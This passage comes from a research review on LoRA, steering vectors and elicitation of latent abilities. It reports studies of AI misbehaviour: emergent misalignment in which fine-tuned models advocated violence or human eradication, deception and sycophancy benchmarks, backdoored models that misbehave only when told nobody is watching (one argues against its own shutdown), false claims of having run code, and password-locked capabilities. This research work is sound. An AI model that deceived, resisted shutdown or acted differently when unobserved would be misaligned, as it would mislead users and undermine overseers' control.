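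In those RoBERTa runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant relation to test accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. These correlations alone do not show that intruders cause forgetting, because longer training and higher learning rates make the whole update larger, which could produce both.

Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. They took the largest one in each trained matrix, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and scaled it by a factor $\lambda$:

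$$W = W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing the intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, reducing them to 70% of their size also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. In a control test, scaling down original singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse.

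This is good evidence that the affected models had changed more than the task required. The control is less informative than it looks, because shrinking an original singular vector removes something the model learned in pretraining, while shrinking an intruder mostly undoes part of the fine-tuning. A better control would remove an equally large, intruder-free part of the update.

LoRA's advantage can also reverse when a developer trains a model on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA model then forgot earlier tasks faster, especially at low rank. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. Keeping the adapters separate would stop these from accumulating.

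### When intruders appear

The number of intruders LoRA creates varies widely between models. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, trained rank-256 adapters by SFT on mathematics and general instructions. Intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8 to 17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none of those in OLMo-2-7B. Full fine-tuning of the Qwen and Llama models produced intruders in at most 0.5% of matrices.

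Xie and Alanwar calculate how strong an update's largest component must be to create an intruder. They assume that its direction is unrelated to the original singular vectors. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values $\sigma_i$, their critical size is

$$\bar\theta = \Bigg[\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z_0}{z_0^2-\sigma_i^2}\Bigg]^{-1},$$

where $z_0$ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. In a large square matrix of random entries, this is about half the largest singular value. A LoRA update should therefore create an intruder when its own largest singular value, including the factor $\alpha/r$, exceeds $\bar\theta$.

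To test this, Xie and Alanwar scaled trained adapters up and down and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. This is a weak test, because using one suitably chosen threshold for all matrices in an adapter did as well, at 83%. The formula is more useful for predicting which matrices contain intruders in the adapter as trained. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. Intruders tended to appear at somewhat lower strengths than predicted, partly because an adapter has several components and any of them can cross the threshold first.

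The formula also helps explain why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. Its updates were spread over about 350 to 385 directions, and the largest component was 100 to 200 times too small to create an intruder. But spreading an update evenly over 385 directions makes each component only about 20 times smaller than if the whole update lay in one direction, so full fine-tuning probably also made smaller updates overall. Its freedom to use many directions may therefore not be the only reason it creates few intruders.

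Intruders can become more common as rank increases before they disappear. With $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased the share of Mistral matrices with intruders from 49% to 91%, because the largest component of the trained update grew. Shuttleworth and colleagues found no intruders at rank 2,048, where a LoRA update can be spread as widely as a full one.

The learning rate matters as much. Xie and Alanwar trained the rank-256 Mistral adapter at two rates. The table also shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia.

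| Mistral-7B | Matrices with intruders | Increase in perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 62.6% | – |
| Learning rate 0.0002 | 91% | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 27% | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The lower rate scored at least as well on the task and caused about a quarter of the damage to ordinary text prediction. A developer who checked only GSM8K would miss this difference. Lowering the rate made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B, whose adapter had caused little forgetting even at the higher rate.

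Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the location of an update matters more than its size. Amplifying the Mistral adapter only in matrices above the predicted threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while amplifying it only in those below the threshold, with the same total norm, raised it to 39. On Qwen and Llama, the difference was only about 1.5-fold. They also capped each matrix's update according to its threshold, which reduced forgetting in Mistral by 62%, but shrinking all the updates equally worked about as well. So the overall strength of the adapter seems to matter more than which matrices a developer protects.

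Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing between adapters with equal scores by counting intruder dimensions, which requires no test data. A developer who has some ordinary text can measure forgetting directly with perplexity, which would also catch damage that produces no intruder dimensions.

### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

The main experiments on intruders used SFT, so they don't show whether rank-1 adapters trained by reinforcement learning also create intruders. The updates from reinforcement learning may be too small to do so. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the average update norm was 0.01 after DAPO and 10.75 after SFT, though both figures come from full fine-tuning. LoRA concentrates its update in fewer directions and needs a higher learning rate, and either difference could bring the update closer to the threshold for creating intruders.

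Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just written, preserves old knowledge better than SFT. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, the three explain this by saying that it favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it updates fewer weights. The KL explanation fits the evidence on rounding better, because changing the number format can remove most of the update's sparsity while the model learns much the same thing.

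## Personas, preferences and misalignment from small interventions

Post-training also shapes a model's dispositions, such as how honest, agreeable or cautious it is. A small adapter can change these dispositions even on inputs very different from its training data, and its rank can affect how widely the change generalizes.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with unmentioned security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned,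 compared with 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

Most later experiments use the same eight questions and a similar scoring rule. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count.

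Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can produce emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, using both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model. After a few dozen examples of safe advice realigned the model, further training on risky advice could make it misaligned again if the safe and risky answers were matched in length. The realignment had seemed permanent in earlier tests, where the safe answers were much longer.

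Rao and colleagues also looked for a training signature that Turner and colleagues had reported, a sharp turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. They saw it in the first round of training but not in later rounds, so it is not a dependable sign of misalignment.

### Adapter rank and the spread of misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, rank-32 LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.3%. Compared with models trained on secure code, LoRA added 3.3 percentage points, while full fine-tuning added 0.2, which is within the noise. The contrast held across four random seeds. Separate runs at different ranks gave these results:

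| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Insecure code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. A rank-64 adapter can represent the same update, so the difference must come from which solution training finds. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn the habit of writing insecure code in isolation. On their account, training instead strengthens a misaligned character that the model can already represent, which also makes insecure code more likely.

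The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The models had not learned the coding habit equally well. In another experiment, full fine-tuning reached an insecure code rate of 9.9%, compared with 1.4% for the rank-1 adapter. Changing the learning rate or length of full fine-tuning, or penalizing the size of the update, did not produce much misalignment. Comparing ranks at equal performance on the coding task would be a clearer test. The pattern also appeared at only one model size. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

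Full fine-tuning is not safer in general. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, 22% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good advice. When they kept only the largest singular components of this update, misalignment rose steadily with the number kept and approached the full update's rate by rank 256. So although a rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment, full fine-tuning may spread the same kind of change over many directions.

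### Whether separate fine-tunes share a direction

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets converge on similar directions in activation space. Nadaf tested this on three adapters that Turner and colleagues had published, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After removing a component common to the measurements, Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the adapters' effects on the activations, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same shape.

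Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap. They defined each direction as the difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and corrected for activations naturally varying more in some directions than others. Cosines between the directions from four datasets ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, while those between repeated runs on the insecure code ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Without the correction, the cosine between the financial and sports directions rose from 0.04 to 0.57. The choice of measure may therefore account for much of the disagreement with Nadaf.

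Some of the similarity may also come from fine-tuning in general. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examines 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained to show a different trait. Their activations all shifted partly along one shared axis, which accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift. If the rest of each shift were unrelated, two models would have a cosine of 0.52², or 0.27. That is far below 0.90, but Nadaf's adapters had more similar training, so their shifts may have more in common. Comparison with random adapters does not rule out a general fine-tuning effect, because random adapters are untrained. Adapters trained on good advice in the same three domains would be a better control.

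Nadaf also produced misalignment without fine-tuning. He ran the original model on identical answers, preceded by instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small subspace. Adding a vector from this subspace at increasing strength raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. The fine-tuned model's rate was 27.7%, and a random vector had no effect.

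Blocking the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment to zero, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Blocking it after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment. Either the fine-tuned model also relies on directions outside the subspace, or blocking the subspace at that stage is a weaker intervention.

### Equal misalignment rates, different behaviour

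A steering vector and a fine-tuned model with equal misalignment rates may still behave differently. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for eight models on 13 datasets, and measured how much each behaviour increased as a share of the room it had to increase:

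$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(\text{after})-r_b(\text{before})}{1-r_b(\text{before})}.$$

Here $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$. If deception rises from 60% to 70%, for example, $\Delta_b$ is 0.25.

On the usual eight questions, 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates. But in the median pair, the behaviour that differed most had a gap of 0.28, four times the gap from resampling the test questions. The usual rate still tracked overall misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Deception, the most common source of large gaps, was already frequent before training (46 to 70%), so this measure magnifies small changes in it.

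The models also differed greatly in how easily they became misaligned, with an average increase in misalignment of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary error. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had little effect on Qwen3.8 because most of its layers process sequences with components that the adapters did not change, but the adapters did change the MLPs in all 64 layers. Full fine-tuning would help show whether Qwen3.8 is resistant to this training or the adapters were too limited.

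### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, building on earlier work with contrasting examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. For each trait, the model answers questions under one instruction to show the trait and another to avoid it. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the average residual stream at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of answer $x$, the persona vector is

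$$v_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in D^+}h_\ell(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in D^-}h_\ell(x),$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of answers. Since a model may not follow its instructions, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses only pairs in which a judge gives the first answer at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the second less than 50.

The same vector can measure what fine-tuning has done. A researcher records the average activations before and after training and computes how far they moved along the vector:

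$$\text{shift}=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

A positive shift suggests that the model now shows more of the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors could predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints still steer the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

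Chen and colleagues also added a trait's vector during fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring that trait. Adding the vector reduced how much training pushed the weights in that direction. Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite in a 7-billion-weight model, subtracting a misalignment direction while they trained the model on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50% on average over three seeds, while subtracting random directions did not raise it. They explain the increase as training compensating for the subtraction.

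Opposite traits can have opposing persona vectors without having opposing fine-tuning shifts. *PERSONA* (2026) finds strongly negative cosines between the vectors for opposite traits, which is nearly guaranteed by construction because swapping the two sets of answers used to compute a vector reverses it. But in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the fine-tuning shifts had positive cosines for all 276 pairs of models, including those trained on opposite traits.

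A shared drift can hide such an opposition. If training on honesty moves the activations by (3, 1) and training on dishonesty moves them by (3, −1), the cosine between the shifts is 0.8, even though the trait-specific parts point in opposite directions. Shared drift may not be the whole explanation, since only one of the six groups of related behaviours in those models matched an activation direction more closely than chance would predict.

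### Preference training as a common shift

If fine-tuning often moves a model along a few trait directions, preference training such as DPO might do little more than that. Suppose we could change only a fixed vector $s$, added just before the unembedding. Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the unembedding rows for the next tokens of a preferred and a rejected answer. The vector then changes the log-odds between these tokens by

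$$(u_+-u_-)\cdot s.$$

One vector can satisfy many preferences if the differences $u_+-u_-$ mostly point in a similar direction, as they might for a warmer tone. It helps much less with factual accuracy, because if "yes" is right for half the questions and "no" for the other half, the differences cancel. This limit is strict only for a vector added at the end of the network, since one added in an earlier layer can have different effects on different inputs.

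Released models change very little during DPO, but a small update can still have high rank. A direct test would be to keep only the largest components of a DPO update and measure how often the resulting model still gives the preferred kind of answer on new prompts.

### Why steering sometimes backfires

Most experiments on how reliably steering works use vectors computed from contrasting examples. These vectors are computed without testing whether adding them produces the desired behaviour, so one can fail even when a better vector exists at the same layer. In the reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, by contrast, training adjusted the vectors to improve the model's answers.

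In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied computed steering vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality. A vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. For example, a vector that raises the chance of the desired answer by 20 points on 70% of questions and lowers it by 20 points on the rest would have an average gain of 8 points. Braun also notes that researchers have linked refusal to directions in activation space, so steering can affect a model's safety behaviour as well as its style.

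Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. This closely resembles the condition under which a single vector could satisfy many preferences. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a constant vector fails when one direction cannot approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

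Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, look for the cause within the vector itself. They define a loss $L(v)$ that is low when the steered model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Its second derivatives form a matrix

$$H=\nabla_v^2L(v),$$

which describes how sharply the loss curves as the vector changes. Apart from the slope, a change of length 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss in a direction with curvature 100, but only 0.0005 in a direction with curvature 0.1. They call the 15 directions with the greatest curvature sharp.

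Azizi and colleagues found that sharp directions typically held only 1 to 5% of a steering vector's squared norm, or about 10 to 22% of its length. Yet when they steered with this part alone, the model favoured the opposite word over the desired one on 53 to 100% of inputs in each of the 36 combinations of three models, four behaviours and three layers. They call this a reversal, but their score compares the two words' probabilities only after steering, so it also counts cases where the model already favoured the opposite word. Measuring the change from the unsteered model would be clearer.

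Their results on whole answers are more useful. Removing the sharp part improved steering in all 25 conditions they tested, even though it barely changed the vector (the cosine with the original stayed above 0.974). This suggests that some steering failures come from how researchers compute the vector, not from the limits of adding a constant.

### Traits, identities and strength

The behaviour being steered also matters. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, using Chen and colleagues' approach at one layer. A judge scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100, and they compared the results with those from the same model given a written instruction.

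| Type of behaviour | Steering | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar roles, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify general tendencies but cannot easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. They tested only computed vectors at a single layer, so their experiment does not rule out that some other vector could do this.

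Scores for most behaviours peaked at low or moderate steering strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined across the whole range. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with instructions. The steering average may include settings that were plainly too strong, so the loss of coherence at the best strength could be smaller.

Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the distance between the positive and negative examples. This need not contradict Braun, because a large distance does not guarantee good separation. Two groups whose averages differ by 10 overlap heavily if each has a spread of 10, while groups whose averages differ by only 2 hardly overlap if each has a spread of 0.5.

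### What steering costs in capability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths under an explicit limit on lost capability. The experiments steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, giving 56 cases. Raj selected the layer and strength on one set of questions and tested that setting on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks stayed within the limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

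| Allowed loss on each benchmark | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering carried over well to new questions. Across all the selected settings, it moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 points, while random vectors had almost no effect. Failures under the 1-point limit came mainly from the capability tests, and some may reflect uncertainty instead of real damage. For example, if steering changed the outcome on 10% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses, accuracy would not change, but the setting would still fail because the margin of error would be more than a point.

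Interventions that passed these tests could still damage other abilities. With the 3-point limit, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, although only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Tiny adapters in robotics can likewise pass the tests their developers chose and still damage other skills.

Results on multiple-choice questions also did not always carry over to free text. They did for sycophancy, which a judge rated from 0 to 4 in written answers. The average was 1.35 with steering against sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, so a vector that reduced hallucination on multiple-choice questions could slightly increase it in written answers.

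Researchers have rarely compared steering against LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same behaviours. AxBench, released in 2025, provides a common benchmark for steering methods, but Ostermann and colleagues point out that most studies compare these methods only with one another or with prompting. Kunda and colleagues compared constant vectors with weight adapters on writing style, but the vectors acted at one layer and the adapters at every layer.

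## Whether a small adapter shows that the ability was already there

When a very small adapter recovers most of the gain from full fine-tuning, many researchers conclude that post-training only elicits abilities the model learned in pretraining. Before the smallest adapters existed, *LIMA* (2023) proposed a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (here, post-training) teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough for post-training, so the LIMA team built a training set of only 1,000 prompts and answers. Morris and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their 13-number adapter.

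A high score from a small adapter shows that some model close to the base model can do the task, but not whether the base model could already do it.

### What 208 bits can hold

The strongest case for elicitation is a counting argument. An adapter made of thirteen 16-bit numbers takes up 208 bits, so for a given base model, set of frozen directions and code, there are at most $2^{208}$ possible adapters.

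Suppose such an adapter worked by storing answers. If a test has $N$ problems, each with $m$ equally likely answers, a table that gets all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of them right needs at least

$$N\big[\log_2 m - H(\epsilon) - \epsilon\log_2(m-1)\big]\ \text{bits},$$

where $H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$. For 1,000 problems with ten possible answers each, 91% accuracy takes about 2,600 bits. Correcting a model that already gets 76% right would still take about 830.

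The adapter also can't contain a general method for solving word problems, because its 208 bits can store only 26 typed characters. Nearly everything needed to solve the problems must therefore come from the base model, the fixed scheme and the problem text. This holds only if the developer fixes the scheme before seeing the test answers, since otherwise the scheme could contain them.

The argument weakens quickly as adapters grow. Llama needed about 500 trained numbers to reach 85% on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, that is 8,000 bits, which is more than the answer table requires. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B is 44 million bits, or 5.5 megabytes, enough to hold a substantial program. The adapter could still be eliciting an existing ability, but its size no longer shows that it must be.

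### Stored skills, combinable parts and reachable settings

A short instruction can make a fixed system compute something it has never computed before. The 15 characters `print(2**521-1)` make a Python interpreter output a 157-digit prime number. The interpreter already contained exponentiation, subtraction and printing, but not the number itself.

An ability can be "already there" in several senses. The model may have the skill stored and already use it on some inputs or with the right prompt. It may have only the parts of the skill and never combine them. Or the behaviour may just be reachable, meaning that some setting of the adapter produces it, whether or not the model contains anything like the skill.

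The fact that an adapter can produce a behavior is weak evidence on its own, because universality theorems show that suitable biases or prompts can make even random networks compute almost anything. But those constructions need a great many trained numbers. When the adapter has only 208 bits, the base model has to supply most of the computation, which a random network is very unlikely to do. This counting argument shows that pretraining matters, but not whether the base model already had the skill or only the parts that the adapter combines.

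The same ambiguity affects the common view that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. Take a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, where each input is 0 or 1, so its output is always 0. If a steering vector raises the unit's input by 1, the unit outputs 1 when both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND. If the vector raises it by 2, the unit outputs the sum $x_1+x_2$. The weights that combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ were there before steering, but neither AND nor the sum appeared in the unit's output.

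Amplification is still sometimes the right description. For example, a last-layer vector that makes a model start its answer with "To" only raises the probability of a word the model could already write.

### Measuring the added information

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. The complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that score:

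$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise require a long program require only a short one given a pretrained model. Prompts, small datasets and adapters are then different ways of writing short programs, so their lengths can be compared directly.

A program of 4,358 bits raised the pretrained 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, and one of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%. Before adaptation, the pretrained models in the experiment scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-weight version scored at most 1.1% when it started from random weights, compared with 67.6% when it started from pretrained weights.

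Short programs did not reproduce all the gains from post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested them on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, and none raised the pretrained version's accuracy on GSM8K above 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Part of that difference may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems.

Program length also doesn't measure how much computation the program does. Some of these programs contain a compressed dataset and fine-tune the model on it when they run, so a short program can be enough even for a skill the model acquires during that training. Similarly, a short program can contain the rules of chess and learn to play well from random weights by playing against itself. Chess is therefore simple by this measure even without a pretrained model, although nobody would say that the random weights already had the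 ability to play.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't rule out such a program for mathematics, because they have no good estimate of a task's complexity without a model. Their estimates with a model are only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

An earlier paper, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), examined how much of alignment is superficial. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, it counts as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its output layer, and reasoning tasks need more than that. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested retraining the output layer, it gave neither short programs nor high scores, so it is a poor guide to how little information a task needs.

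Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure information during supervised training. For each of $n$ training examples, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

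Suppose the loss falls from 3 bits per example to 1 over a training set of 1,000 examples, and we add up how far each example's loss is above that final level. If the loss drops all at once after the first ten examples, the total is 20 bits. If it falls steadily, the total is about 1,000 bits, although both models end with the same loss. Donoway and colleagues associate small totals with elicitation and large ones with teaching.

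They explain how one example can be enough by pointing out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2×2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A single demonstration shows which kind of response the developer wants. A rare label can provide many bits about the underlying rule on one occasion, but on average a label can't provide more information than its own entropy, so they go too far in saying that a label with little entropy can provide many bits about the rule.

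The most useful evidence comes from an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues first taught a model the relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator. With the skill known to be present, the information the model needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

They also report that small adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained number in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. Since a LoRA adapter can store 2 bits or more per number, the adapters that fell behind in elicitation were far from full, and something other than storage must have limited them.

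### Testing the inference on known behaviours

Training very few weights can recover much of the gain from full fine-tuning, even without specially chosen directions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly selected weights recovered up to half the gap between a pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. To tell whether such results reflect elicitation of an existing ability, researchers need to compare models that already have the behaviour with models that don't.

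In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built such models by training copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review the answers. For instance, one copy ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another argued against its own shutdown. Control models behaved well under every prompt. Ten attacks designed to expose the hidden behaviour worked about as often on the controls as on the altered models.

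Kane and colleagues then trained 5% of the parameters on open examples of each behaviour, without the special prompt. In all five cases, the altered models learned to show the behaviour more strongly than the controls did. Neither model learned the behaviour when they trained too few parameters, and both learned it when they trained too many.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of an adapter's parameters, the model recovered 64% of the whole adapter's score for falsely claiming to have run code, and none of its score on the other two behaviours.

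So a behaviour that is already there tends to need fewer trained numbers. But this finding compares models or behaviours with each other, and doesn't give an absolute size below which a behaviour must have been present. In another experiment, on Qwen3-14B, the separation was clearest at 10 to 20% of a rank-16 adapter. If that adapter covered every matrix in the layers, 10% of it would still be about 6 million numbers.

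The method also measures a model's tendencies better than its abilities. Gemma 3 27B needed at least 25% of the adapter to learn to answer English questions in Greek, compared with 5% to learn to express distress. Gemma 3 is multilingual and could presumably write Greek already, but it didn't tend to do so when the question was in English.

The failure of a small intervention also doesn't show that an ability is absent. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal certain capabilities only when given a password, then tried to recover them without it. Fine-tuning worked best and prompting with examples worked fairly well, but activation steering was ineffective, even though the models had the capabilities.

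### One attempt or many

Another way to look for an existing ability is to give the base model many attempts. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained versions included the models from Zeng and colleagues that Morris and colleagues used as their full fine-tuning baseline. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

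For example, suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the success rate on one from 10% to 90% but lowers it on the other from 2% to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

The base model's lead doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The trained models' more uniform answers explain only part of the lead, because the base model stayed ahead even when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers equally varied.

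*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong under greedy decoding. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem. But adding the features associated with arithmetic reasoning directly to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. The base model could already produce the solutions, but adding those features wasn't enough to make it do so reliably.

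Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is that, on two problems, the base model gave high per-token probability to the trained model's answers. An answer can pass this test and still be very unlikely as a whole. If a 1,000-token answer has a perplexity of 1.2, the chance of sampling that exact answer is about $10^{-79}$. Repeated sampling is a better test because many different answers may be correct, but any answer with nonzero probability will appear given enough samples. The dispute is therefore about which abilities the base model shows within a practical number of samples.

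RLVR has trouble going beyond that range because it can only reinforce successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, the model has no successful reasoning to learn from.

Longer training may overcome this in some cases. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and the model stagnated or started to get worse.

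The clearest example of a model combining skills it already had is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to simplify Boolean circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. It also used its new shortcuts on a type of problem that training had never required. In related experiments, such strategies emerged only when pretraining had organised basic skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress. They conclude that reinforcement learning builds reliable strategies from weak ingredients in the base model.

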